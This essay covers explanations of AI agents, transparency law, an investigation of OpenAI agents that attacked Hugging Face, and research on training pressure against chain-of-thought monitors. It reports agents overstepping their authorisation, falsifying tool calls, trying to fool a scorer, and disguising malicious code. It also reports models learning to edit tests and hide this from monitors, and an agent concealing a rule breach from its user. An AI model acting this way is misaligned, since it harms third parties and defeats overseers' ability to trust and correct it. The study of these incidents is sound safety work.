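Companies should test what their explanations help people do, instead of asking whether people like them. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) sets out a suitable design. Researchers insert a known error into some pieces of reasoning, present the reasoning in six formats, and ask participants to select the faulty step, say that there is none, or say that they cannot tell. They ask separately how much participants would rely on the reasoning and whether they would verify it first. This would reveal any format that people found easy to understand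 but in which they missed the errors. A travel company could adapt the design by showing customers a mixture of good and bad bookings and counting how many of the bad ones they challenged.

### What agent interfaces should explain

An agent that acts for a user has more to explain than a chatbot, since it takes actions as well as producing answers. Jang and Sundar (2026), in *Less Interaction But More Explanation*, propose three kinds of explanation for such agents:

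- **Action-process explanations** cover how the agent interpreted the goal, what it planned and did, and which tools it used.
- **Uncertainty explanations** cover what the agent assumed, what it does not know and where its work is most likely to be wrong.
- **Coordination explanations** cover how several agents divided a task and settled disagreements. Users may otherwise take agreement between agents as confirmation, even if all of them relied on the same faulty source.

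When a mistake would be expensive, Jang and Sundar want users to see the agent's plan before it acts. In the flight example, the agent would show both fares before buying either, which would remove the traveller's reason to complain. They also warn against showing too much, and think ChatGPT's agent mode displays so many steps that users may lose the motivation to check them.

Their solution is to let users choose which explanations they see and when. This could suit people who already know what worries them, but the traveller does not know there is a partner preference to ask about. Players in the search-robot experiment often failed to ask even about routes that should have puzzled them, so anything that would reverse the user's conclusion should appear without a request. None of the three kinds of explanation explicitly includes the operator's instructions, so a company could provide all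 three and still not mention the partnership.

*Explanations as Dialogues* (Mathur and Desai, 2026) uses invented scenarios to show how accurate information can fail to help a user. Margaret, aged 72, asks a health app which of her symptoms had caused concern. It replies with her average blood pressure, the frequency of her fatigue and a score for how regularly she takes her medicine. The figures are correct, but they confuse her, and she does not mention the matter to her doctor. The app needed to tell her what to raise at the appointment.

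In another scenario, a travel assistant tells David that it chose family-friendly parks because he had said he was travelling with a child. He is satisfied, but he cannot tell whether his remark influenced the recommendation or the assistant only used it afterwards as a justification. Mathur and Desai suggest giving explanations over several turns, so that users can ask about what they have not understood. This would help Margaret, but it could make David's problem worse, since each reply could be another fluent justification.

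*Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior* (Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues, 2022) calls an explanation successful if the understanding it produces does not conflict with the system's behaviour in other cases. In the paper's example, a self-driving car crashes after misreading a 20 km/h sign as 50 km/h. A listener needs to know how the car interpreted the sign, what caused the misreading (debris on the camera) and what else contributed to the crash (a bump in the road). If the explanation omits any of these, the listener may guess it wrongly.

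The message "the best match" leaves a similar gap because it does not state the program's goal, so the traveller assumes the goal was the lowest price. That assumption will fail when the program next picks an expensive partner flight over a cheaper one. Jacovi and colleagues require an explanation only to fit the behaviour people later observe, not to be faithful. This makes their standard easy to test but weak for a traveller who books once a year, because a long time could pass before a booking contradicted a false explanation.

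### An explanation the traveller could use

Users need an explanation to predict what an agent will do, to decide when to rely on it, and to complain when it has treated them badly. In the invented case, the travel company could meet all these needs with a short message:

> We booked you a refundable flight for £285. We also found another refundable flight for £240. We rank partner airlines higher, and in tests without that rule our program usually books the cheaper flight. The program searched 14 airlines and did not check for discounts on their own websites. You can cancel for free until 6 p.m. tomorrow, and you can reply to this message to complain about the ranking.

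The traveller can use the partner rule to predict the next booking, because the rule will apply then too. The list of what the program searched helps the traveller judge when to rely on it. A traveller who wants the lowest price now knows to check the airlines' websites and compare fares before accepting a partner flight. To complain, the traveller needs the deadline for cancelling, the company's admission that the ranking is its own, and the £240 fare, which shows the loss.

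Even if the provider released the whole chain of thought, it would be a poor substitute for this message. The two fares and the partner rule might appear among hundreds of lines about dates and baggage, but the reader would have to recognise that they mattered. Because it records a single run, the chain of thought could not show what the program usually does without the partner rule, which the company can learn only from repeated test bookings. It might also omit how to complain, since the program may not have needed that information.

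The traveller still has to trust the company for part of the message. They can search for the £240 flight and try the cancellation link, but they cannot repeat the test bookings or find out whether the partner rule is the only one that affects the ranking. Someone with access to the instructions and logs would have to check those claims.

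## What regulators, investigators and courts can demand

A voluntary engineering standard describes what outsiders should receive when they check a company's claims about its agent, and European and Californian laws require some disclosures. But when OpenAI's agents attacked another company's systems in July 2026, outside investigators read the agents' reasoning because OpenAI invited them to, on negotiated terms.

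### An engineering standard that asks for honesty

The IEEE 7001-2021 standard sets out how transparent an autonomous system should be to different people. *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft and the arguments behind it. The draft defines transparency as a transfer of information from a system or its designers to a stakeholder. The information must be honest, relevant to the causes of an action or decision, and presented in a form that is meaningful to that stakeholder. The honesty requirement excludes anything false or deceptive, so the message "the best match" would not count as transparency, however easy it was to understand.

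The draft covers five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers and expert witnesses. It grades a system separately for each group, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues give shortened versions of two of the scales, as they apply to robots:

| Level | What end users get | What accident investigators get |
|---|---|---|
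| 0 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | A manual on how the robot behaves in different circumstances | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive visualisation or simulation | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and the robot's physical outputs |
| 3 | Answers to "why did you just do that?" | The log in a standard format, with high-level decisions added |
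| 4 | Answers to "what would you do if…?" | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

Investigators get records rather than the explanations users get at every level. Level 2 gives investigators roughly an execution trace, and level 4 adds the robot's reasons, which brings what they receive close to the internal record. Winfield and colleagues model their approach on air accident investigation and consider a flight recorder essential for autonomous systems too. They note that logging reasons requires access to processes inside the control system that its software interface would not normally expose.

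Level 4 is harder to reach with a language model, because a company could log every word of the model's chain of thought without recording the reasons for its behaviour. The standard's drafters debated a related problem. Some information is hard to use without context, but a system that supplies the context is interpreting its own behaviour and may introduce errors or bias.

The grades for different groups are independent, and a system complies if it reaches level 1 for at least one group. In a fictional example, the maker of a hospital vacuum cleaner aims for level 3 for investigators, because the robot has few behaviours and does not learn. That reasoning would not justify stopping at level 3 for an agent that can search, buy and cancel, and that learned its behaviour in training. The honesty requirement implies that a robot's answer to "why did you just do that?" should match the reasons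 in its log, but neither scale includes a check that it does.

### What European data law gives the person affected

Unlike voluntary standards, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, binds companies. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may still make such decisions where a contract requires them, the person explicitly consents, or the law authorises them. If it relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result and ask for a human to intervene. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

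Paying an extra £45 for a flight would probably not be a significant enough effect, but having a job application rejected could be. The invented applicant, whom a hiring agent turned down, citing her lack of management experience, would therefore have a stronger claim than the traveller. She would lose this particular protection if a person had genuinely made the decision and used the agent only for advice.

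In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, 27 February 2025), the EU Court of Justice explained what "meaningful information" means. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

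The words "actually applied" require a faithful explanation, so a company cannot satisfy them by constructing a plausible argument for the result afterwards, as a reconstructive explainer would. Handing over a long chain of thought would not satisfy the Court either, because the applicant must be able to understand the explanation. The case concerned credit scoring, where the company can usually find out how its formula works. An employer that rents a language model may not know which principles the model applied, but the ruling does not exempt it for that reason.

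The Court also suggested that, instead of publishing the formula, it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. The employer could tell the applicant that the agent would have accepted her with three years of management experience. That could be true and still mislead her if the agent would also have accepted her with a man's name. If the employer can choose which change to report, it can choose an innocent one, so she would need to ask specifically about her name or have someone else test its effect.

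Companies often object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that raises this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. National law cannot always put trade secrets first. The same official could therefore see both the explanation and some of the evidence behind it, and would be well placed to notice a contradiction. But the official's task is to decide what to disclose, and the procedure begins only if the company claims secrecy.

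### Records and explanations under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used for hiring and for assessing people's credit. Booking flights is not on the list, so the traveller would have to rely on consumer law. The Act distinguishes the *provider*, which develops a system or has it developed, from the *deployer*, which uses it. Four of its articles send different information to different people:

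| Article | Who is responsible | Who receives the information | What it contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Authorities and bodies that assess the system | Technical documentation, drawn up before the system goes on sale and kept up to date |
| 12 | Provider, which must build in logging | Provider and deployer, and authorities on request | An automatic log of events |
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Instructions for interpreting and using the system's output |
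| 86 | Deployer | A person significantly affected by a decision | The AI's role in the decision and the decision's main elements |

An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as toys. Until the duties apply, an employer that wants to explain a decision may have no logs, because nobody was required to build logging into the system.

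Even then, Article 12 requires a log of events, not reasons, and doesn't specifically require a system to preserve its chain of thought. This is closer to level 2 of the IEEE scale for investigators than to level 4. Providers and deployers must normally keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an applicant who learns a year later that men with similar records got interviews may find that the logs have been deleted.

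No article requires anyone to compare all these accounts. Suppose the provider's tests showed that the hiring agent treated women's applications differently, and the provider recorded this in the technical documentation. The employer might know nothing about the tests and write to an applicant, in good faith, that she was rejected for lack of experience. An authority with the documentation, the logs and the employer's letter could find the conflict, but the applicant would see only the letter.

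The Act has separate accuracy requirements. Instructions under Article 13 must be complete and correct, and a company that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide turnover. Article 86 requires only "clear and meaningful" explanations. After *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, it would be hard to argue that a false explanation is meaningful, although that ruling interpreted a different law.

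### A ban on misleading statements in California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of the most powerful AI models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from those models or how they manage them. Large developers also must not mislead anyone about whether they follow their own published safety framework. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

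This comes closer to requiring consistency than the European provisions do, because it covers what a company tells both the public and officials. If a developer told its customers that it monitored every agent and told the state that it monitored half of them, at least one of those statements would be false. But it applies only to catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. It does not cover telling a traveller that the more expensive flight was "the best match".

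SB 53 also requires developers to report *critical safety incidents* to the state. These include a loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An agent could break into another company without clearly meeting either description. Officials also need to know what a model did to enforce these rules, and the company holds the records.

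### What investigators of the Hugging Face attack could read

In early July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a practice program through one specified weakness and retrieve a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of those joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data.

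Two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what had happened. They accepted no payment, but OpenAI gave them roughly $400,000 of free access to its models for the analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws mainly on a copy of the agents' main message board, with more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and raw chain of thought.

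This was far more than a reasoning summary, but not the whole internal record. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had since deactivated and encrypted. The investigators could not query this model, so they could not rerun an agent with one instruction changed to see what had influenced it. They apparently had no activations either. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that the word "activation" does not occur in METR's 91 pages. The investigators could therefore read the agents' written reasons, but had few ways to test whether those were the real ones.

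The selection of transcripts mattered as much as their contents. OpenAI first supplied about 80, then about 200 more, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. To test whether the set was complete, the investigators took a random sample of messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Fifteen of the sampled messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three of those to an agent in the set. OpenAI later traced six of the 15, and its own larger check suggested that the set held roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

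OpenAI then ran a simple search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. This time the investigators traced 93 of 100 sampled messages to the exact action that had sent them. They estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. They learned only during this last visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts. A report based on the earlier selection could have been accurate about every transcript in it and still have missed the falsification. The investigators could measure how much activity was missing from the transcripts because they had a second record, the message board, to compare them with.

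### What the agents wanted

The developers of ExploitGym estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to solve in the intended way. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and within hours some had worked out how to produce the correct string without breaking into anything. They could have submitted it and passed, but they believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and fail them for cheating. OpenAI had not set up such a check. According to METR, the attack on Hugging Face grew out of efforts to learn how this scorer worked and how to fool it.

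The investigators had a language model label the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. Each agent could have several motives, and the model labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in task solutions or other agents' transcripts, 66 in credentials or shared infrastructure, and 21 in helping other agents. When limited to one main motive per agent, it labeled about 60% with the scorer and about 30% with solutions or transcripts. The investigators did not have time to check these labels carefully. They also warn that the two leading motives were hard to separate, since an agent might want another agent's transcript for reasons other than copying its answer.

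The chains of thought also showed that agents often knew they were exceeding their instructions. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but decided to continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A few held back from particular actions on ethical grounds, and one refused to take part. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did so.

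At least 96 transcripts contained falsified tool calls, in which an agent appeared to run one command while something else produced the result. The examples METR found were small, obvious tests. The agents' written reasoning about such tampering was about the automated scorer, and METR found only rare, weak signs that the agents wanted to deceive people. The clearest cases involved Hugging Face, where agents gave malicious material harmless-sounding descriptions.

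This distinction is easy to lose when others retell the findings. The Indian Express, in *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, reported that the agents had tried to keep their hacking plans secret. Readers would naturally take that to mean the agents tried to hide the plans from OpenAI's staff, a stronger claim than the evidence in METR's report supports.

### What stayed uncertain

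Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long, so the investigators relied on AI agents to read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the incident. The agents reading the transcripts made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. One missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. When one attacker disguised malicious code as a routine test, the first analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first had, if anything, overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the action.

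METR could not rule out that the analysing agents had lied, though it noticed no case of it. A second analysis by a different model might have had different blind spots. Outside evaluators cannot always choose which model they use, however. OpenAI temporarily asked the UK's AISI to process the full reasoning of OpenAI's models only with OpenAI's own models, and AISI complained about the condition. Such a restriction can protect a company's secrets, but the company then supplies both the evidence and the tool for interpreting it.

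The falsified tool calls also cast doubt on the transcripts, because successful tampering might leave no sign in them. METR thinks large-scale tampering is unlikely, because it would have expected to find some cases more sophisticated than the crude tests it saw but short of perfect deception, and it found none. The chains of thought are also imperfect evidence, although the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) describes them as often meaningfully correlated with a model's high-level reasoning.

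Other questions stayed open because the agreement with OpenAI excluded them. The investigators examined seven questions about events between 26 June and 13 July, and nearly all their data came from the last week of that period. They did not assess the safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or OpenAI's own investigation and planned remedies (Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*). They also did not study how the behaviour had arisen in training. Yet METR had called in July for independent investigators to trace agents' motives to how companies had trained and deployed them, The Decoder reported.

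Buck Shlegeris, the head of Redwood Research, told The Indian Express that the investigation had arguably missed the most important events, in which agents later compromised OpenAI's own infrastructure. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, rejected intellectual property as an excuse for limiting access, because outsiders can examine nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect.

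### How the findings compare with OpenAI's account

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It said the models had obtained test solutions from a Hugging Face database, according to *OpenAI & Hugging Face probe AI cyber security incident* (Tarre, 2026). The Decoder summarised OpenAI's account as agents breaking in to steal solutions. METR's report changes the account of the agents' motives. Most agents wanted solutions, among other things, but the scorer was more often the main motive.

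The difference affects how to prevent another attack. If the agents had only wanted answers, OpenAI could have concentrated on keeping answers out of their reach. METR's account suggests that OpenAI also needs to avoid giving agents impossible tasks, and to consider what they will do to get past a check that they believe exists. The July account was incomplete, and could have led an engineer or a regulator to the wrong remedy. That doesn't show that OpenAI was hiding the motive, because the company was still investigating and METR's own understanding changed substantially on each visit.

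For several weeks, OpenAI told the public little. Fortune (2026) reported that at the end of July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post. OpenAI published its full account on 26 August, the same day as METR. Its summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agrees with METR on the main facts: an internal research model was chiefly responsible, and the agents communicated through unauthorised channels and got into other organisations' systems. The Indian Express found that OpenAI's technical report covered the whole two months of the incident, but in less depth than METR's report, which covered a single week.

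Agreement between the two reports is weaker confirmation than it might appear, because OpenAI supplied METR's evidence and METR's findings informed OpenAI's report. METR did not see that report before publication and had no mandate to check it, so one of OpenAI's most important claims went untested. According to OpenAI's report, as Henry quotes it, the company's current system for monitoring chains of thought would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An outsider could test this by running the monitor on the original transcripts, but the investigators' remit did not cover how well safeguards worked. OpenAI's technical report presents more monitoring of this kind as one of its remedies, so the claim also bears on whether that remedy will work.

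The public did not receive everything METR wrote, either. Its private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30 for intellectual property reasons, so METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI could remove any non-public information, but METR could say whether it considered an unexplained removal important. METR stated that, apart from the redactions noted in its text, OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot compare the two versions, so they have to trust METR on this. METR also disclosed that its wish to avoid discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had influenced some of its editing decisions.

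### Whether accountability needs readable reasoning

In *Suspicious Minds*, O'Keefe and Winter (2026) start from the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents involving agents from Anthropic and Google. They argue that AI which people cannot monitor undermines accountability, and that developers should not give up the ability to scrutinise their systems in order to make them more capable. If models stop writing out their reasoning in readable form, investigators will lose the kind of evidence METR relied on.

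The opposing view is that investigators should care more about what went into an agent, what it did and who approved it. Bryson's argument that only humans can be held accountable lends some support to this view, as does her advice to log inputs and outputs. An agent's actions affect other people regardless of what it wrote beforehand, and a court doesn't need to know what someone was thinking to establish that they broke into a database.

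METR's evidence supports part of each position. The agents sent their messages through tool calls, so a log of those calls would include the messages even with the reasoning removed. In many of them, the agents discussed how to trick the scorer, and an investigator could have worked out much of the motive from the messages, along with how the agents organised the work. The written reasoning gave more evidence of what the agents knew and intended. It showed that they recognised the attack as out of bounds, and that they falsified commands to fool a scorer and not, as far as anyone could tell, to fool people. Anyone deciding whether an agent had misunderstood its instructions or disregarded them would need that evidence.

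Agents had also learned to falsify the tool calls in the record. METR looked for evidence that agents planned to manipulate their chains of thought to fool the scorer and found none. After one command returned a fake result, the agent noted in its reasoning that the falsification had worked. In that case, the reasoning described the agent's action more accurately than the log did.

But neither the agents' reasoning nor their tool calls can explain the decisions that people made. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents caused an outage on the server they were misusing, and OpenAI began a security investigation the next day. It paused several evaluations, then replaced the server's contents, which erased an earlier message board. On 7 July it approved restarting the experiments, and by the next evening agents had set up the board they would use in the attack. To judge the decision to restart,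 a regulator or court would need to know who approved it and what they had been told about the earlier messages, but METR had agreed not to examine certain subjects, including OpenAI's handling of its own investigation.

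## What happens when written reasoning is trained to look good

METR learned a lot from the agents' chains of thought in the Hugging Face attack because they included statements that no company would want a customer to read, such as admissions that the agents were exceeding their instructions. A company that wanted to show designers and users the same text would have to train its model to stop writing such statements. The designers would then lose the passages that help them most, and the model might still behave the same way.

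Developers train reasoning models with *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task many times, a program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Usually the score depends on the result. If it also depends on the chain of thought, training changes what the model writes there, whether or not it changes what the model does.

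### What a penalty teaches

Suppose a model has to make a faulty program pass a set of tests. Repairing the program works 60% of the time and so earns an average of 0.6 points. Editing the tests so that they always pass is a shortcut that earns 1 point. The developers notice that the model often writes about the shortcut before taking it, so they deduct 0.5 points whenever the chain of thought mentions it:

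| What the model does | Average reward without the penalty | Average reward with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs the program | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Takes the shortcut and mentions it | 1 | 0.5 |
| Takes the shortcut silently | 1 | 1 |

Leaving a shortcut out of the written reasoning brings the model no extra reward unless there is a penalty. The penalty makes the reward for an omitted shortcut twice that for an admitted one, so training favours leaving shortcuts out.

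The penalty can still do some good. Repairing the program now earns more than taking a shortcut that appears in the written reasoning, so a model that can't take the shortcut without planning it in writing earns more by repairing the program. If silent attempts at the shortcut succeeded only half the time, they would earn 0.5, and repairing the program would earn the most. Working silently does seem to hurt performance on difficult tasks. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Gemini 4 Argon* that Google's model of that name can often evade a monitor that reads its reasoning, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does. This disadvantage will shrink as models get better at solving problems without written working.

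Developers could penalise the shortcut itself, but they would have to detect it. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues tested two monitors while OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced model. The model had discovered two ways to cheat on nearly every coding task. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60% of the cheating cases, while one that also read the chain of thought caught 95%. Developers may therefore be tempted to base a penalty on the chain of thought.

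Baker and colleagues tried that with a less advanced model. They gave it small programs to fix. It was able to edit the tests, but its instructions forbade this. An attempt counted as cheating if it passed every test but failed after the researchers undid the model's changes to the tests. Another model, GPT-4o, looked for signs of cheating in the chain of thought alone.

Without a penalty, the model learned to cheat and wrote about it openly. By halfway through training, GPT-4o caught nearly every case. In a second run, the model earned its reward only if it passed the tests without alerting GPT-4o. It cheated less and produced more genuine repairs than in the first run, but it still cheated at a significant rate, and GPT-4o caught almost none of it. In a typical case, the model wrote about which files to inspect and what to double-check, then changed a test so it would always pass.

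The penalty brought only benefits early in training, so a developer might hope to stop before the model learned to hide its cheating. Baker and colleagues could tell when that happened because they had designed tasks on which a simple program could detect cheating. Developers often have no such check, so a falling number of alerts would look to them like success. The experiment was limited, however, to cheating simple enough to need little planning. More complicated cheating may be harder to do without writing it out.

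### Google's training run

In October 2026, Google reported on a small training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct pressure on what a model wrote in its reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

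The 61% figure measures the use of certain words, not how many shortcuts the model discussed. As a rough calculation, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts in a given number of attempts at the start and 126 in the same number at the end, matching the increase in signs. It would have mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of only 10%, while the number it didn't mention would have risen from 11 to 46. On these assumptions, much of the decline in those words came from shortcuts that the model still mentioned, but in fewer or different words.

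At the end of training, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning still had some use. But a designer who judged the problem by counting those mentions would have thought it was shrinking when it was probably growing.

The model most likely stopped mentioning shortcuts because of the training pressure on its reasoning. In a comparable run after Google had removed access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. But Google had not designed the runs as an experiment, and the results do not show how quickly a larger model would change. They also do not show that the model meant to deceive anyone. Training reinforces whatever scores well, so a model can learn to stop mentioning shortcuts without any plan to conceal them.

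### OpenAI's accident

In May 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally scored some models' chains of thought (CoT) during reinforcement learning (RL), but it found no large loss. Redwood Research saw an early draft of OpenAI's account and assessed the evidence in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. OpenAI uses language models called graders to score some training attempts. For several recent models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, some graders could read the chain of thought. OpenAI discovered this by building a system to detect the problem and running it on past training. Anthropic had made the same kind of mistake with three models, including Claude Opus 4.6, exposing their reasoning in 8% of training attempts.

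OpenAI's conclusion rested mainly on two findings. Letting graders see the reasoning had no easily measured effect on their scores, and OpenAI's general measure of how well a monitor can detect a model's behaviour stayed fairly constant during the affected training. OpenAI reran the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found that the measure was unaffected, but it did not rerun the training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

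Redwood Research mostly agreed, and judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the mistake had raised about releasing the models. But the evidence rules out only large effects. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote about wanting power in 0.1% of the attempts that the affected graders scored, and the graders marked it down each time. These graders scored 1.5% of all attempts, so the lower marks would affect only 15 attempts in a million. The model might still learn to leave out such remarks without any change in the general measure. Redwood put the chance that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence at roughly 3%. OpenAI staff thought the scenario unlikely but could not share their reasons.

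OpenAI also ran experiments in which it deliberately rewarded or penalised features of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded. Most of these experiments affected more attempts than the accidents had, yet the reasoning did not change substantially. Redwood found this convincing for the features OpenAI tested, but noted that rare admissions might disappear at a different rate.

### Why the outcomes differed

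One likely difference is how much mentioning a shortcut lowered the model's score. Google attributes the fall in mentions to direct pressure on the reasoning, which suggests that mentions did lower the score there. At OpenAI, the graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could read the reasoning. If a mention in the invented example lowered the score by 0.005 points instead of 0.5, the model would earn 0.995 for a shortcut it mentioned and 1 for one it didn't. Training would still favour not mentioning the shortcut, but perhaps too weakly for the model to learn to leave it out of its reasoning.

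Whether a difference in reward is small enough to ignore depends on the amount of training. Redwood Research worries that companies now train their models so extensively that even a tiny difference could add up. OpenAI knows how much training it did, but the figure is commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot calculate whether the difference was small enough.

The companies also measured different things. Google counted how often its model left one kind of behaviour out of its reasoning. OpenAI used a general measure, so its result doesn't rule out a change in one particular behaviour. Differences between the models may matter too. Cheng notes that Gemini models score higher than OpenAI's on CoTControl, a benchmark of how well models control what they write in their reasoning. Such control might help a model learn to leave things out, although nobody has shown that it explains the companies'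 different results.

### Leaving the reasoning alone

After the experiment by Baker and colleagues, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) advised developers to avoid the problem by not putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. Users can still get a summary from a separate model, as they now do from the main providers. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google says that it similarly avoids training its models against the monitors that read their reasoning, or using the monitors' output as a training signal.

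Under this rule, the travel program could write "partner airlines take priority" without losing any reward, and a second model would write the message to the traveller. The company could train the second model to be polite, brief and accurate without changing how the travel program reasons.

The rule may make models less capable or more expensive to run, which Baker and colleagues call a "monitorability tax". In their experiment, the penalised model produced more genuine repairs, an improvement that developers give up if they follow the rule. Developers also have to avoid penalising long chains of thought, even though shorter ones would be cheaper, because the penalty could push a model to do more of its reasoning without writing it down.

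Training on the answer can change the reasoning even when the reasoning is not scored. The same network writes both, and it writes the answer after the reasoning, so a change that keeps a subject out of the answer may also keep it out of the reasoning. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, calls this "feedback spillover". The researchers gave a model puzzles about which objects set off a detector and penalised it for using the word "detector" in its answer. They then checked whether the model also used the word less in its reasoning, which they had not penalised. As the title indicates, training on answers can have this effect. A travel company that trained its program never to mention commissions to customers might find that the program had also stopped mentioning them in its chain of thought.

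Users can create a similar pressure without seeing the original reasoning. Baker and colleagues point out that if people choose between answers shown with summaries of the reasoning, and a company trains the model on their choices, the model may learn to reason in ways that produce appealing summaries. Travellers might prefer a booking whose summary mentioned a convenient departure to one whose summary mentioned a partner airline. The company would then be rewarding the reasoning indirectly, even if its engineers had never scored it.

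When a monitor flags cheating, engineers often fix the flaw in the task that made it possible. This can also favor cheating that the model doesn't write about, which continues to earn rewards because engineers fix only the flaws that the monitor helps them find. Baker and colleagues, who made such repairs at OpenAI, found no evidence of harm but thought the possibility needed study.

Reasoning can also become less revealing when developers reward only success. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) reports experiments on programming, mathematics and formal proofs. In mathematics and proofs, a monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the models had no incentive to evade it. Adding a reward for satisfying the monitor reduced its accuracy further in all three subjects.

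The researchers could counteract this by adding a reward for *mutual information*, here a measure of how much the reasoning reveals about the output. In programming and mathematics, the monitor became almost as accurate as it did with a reward based on labelled examples. This suggests that developers may sometimes do better to reward informative reasoning than to leave it alone. They would have to check that the reasoning stayed informative about the behaviour they cared about, because it could reveal a lot about the model's answer and still omit a shortcut.

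Redwood Research considers it very plausible that spillover and the practice of training new models on the output of old ones both matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. Training on old models' output may pass on any habit of leaving things out. Redwood therefore thinks that campaigners and companies should not concentrate too heavily on preventing accidents like OpenAI's. The rule against scoring reasoning is still worth following, because direct penalties are known to make models leave things out of their reasoning, and developers can avoid them. But developers cannot assume that reasoning is candid just because they never scored it.

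### Two texts that can disagree

If an agent's chain of thought is separate from its reply, the two can contradict each other. *Is Gemini 3 Scheming in the Wild?* describes an agent that recognised in its chain of thought that it was breaking a rule, but concealed this from the user in its reply.

Such a conflict can help a designer. If the travel program's reasoning mentions the partner preference but its message to the traveller does not, anyone who compares the two can find the omission. If the company had trained the reasoning to read like a message to a customer, both texts might leave the preference out, and comparing them would not reveal the omission.

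The company also has to be careful how it responds to a conflict. If it deducted points from the travel program whenever the two texts disagreed, the program could avoid the penalty by mentioning the partnership in both texts or in neither. Leaving it out of both would earn more if travellers gave lower ratings to messages that mentioned it and those ratings also counted towards the program's score. It would be safer to correct the message, or retrain the model that wrote it, and keep the program's reasoning out of the scoring. This is possible only if a different model writes the message, because when an agent writes its own account for the user, the same network produces both texts, and training it to write a better account may also change its reasoning.

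## When the agent reports on its own conduct

In many products, the model that did the work also writes the report on it. A *self-report* is an agent's account of its own conduct, written after it acts, such as a coding agent's list of the changes it made. Users often see only the self-report, so they judge the work by it.

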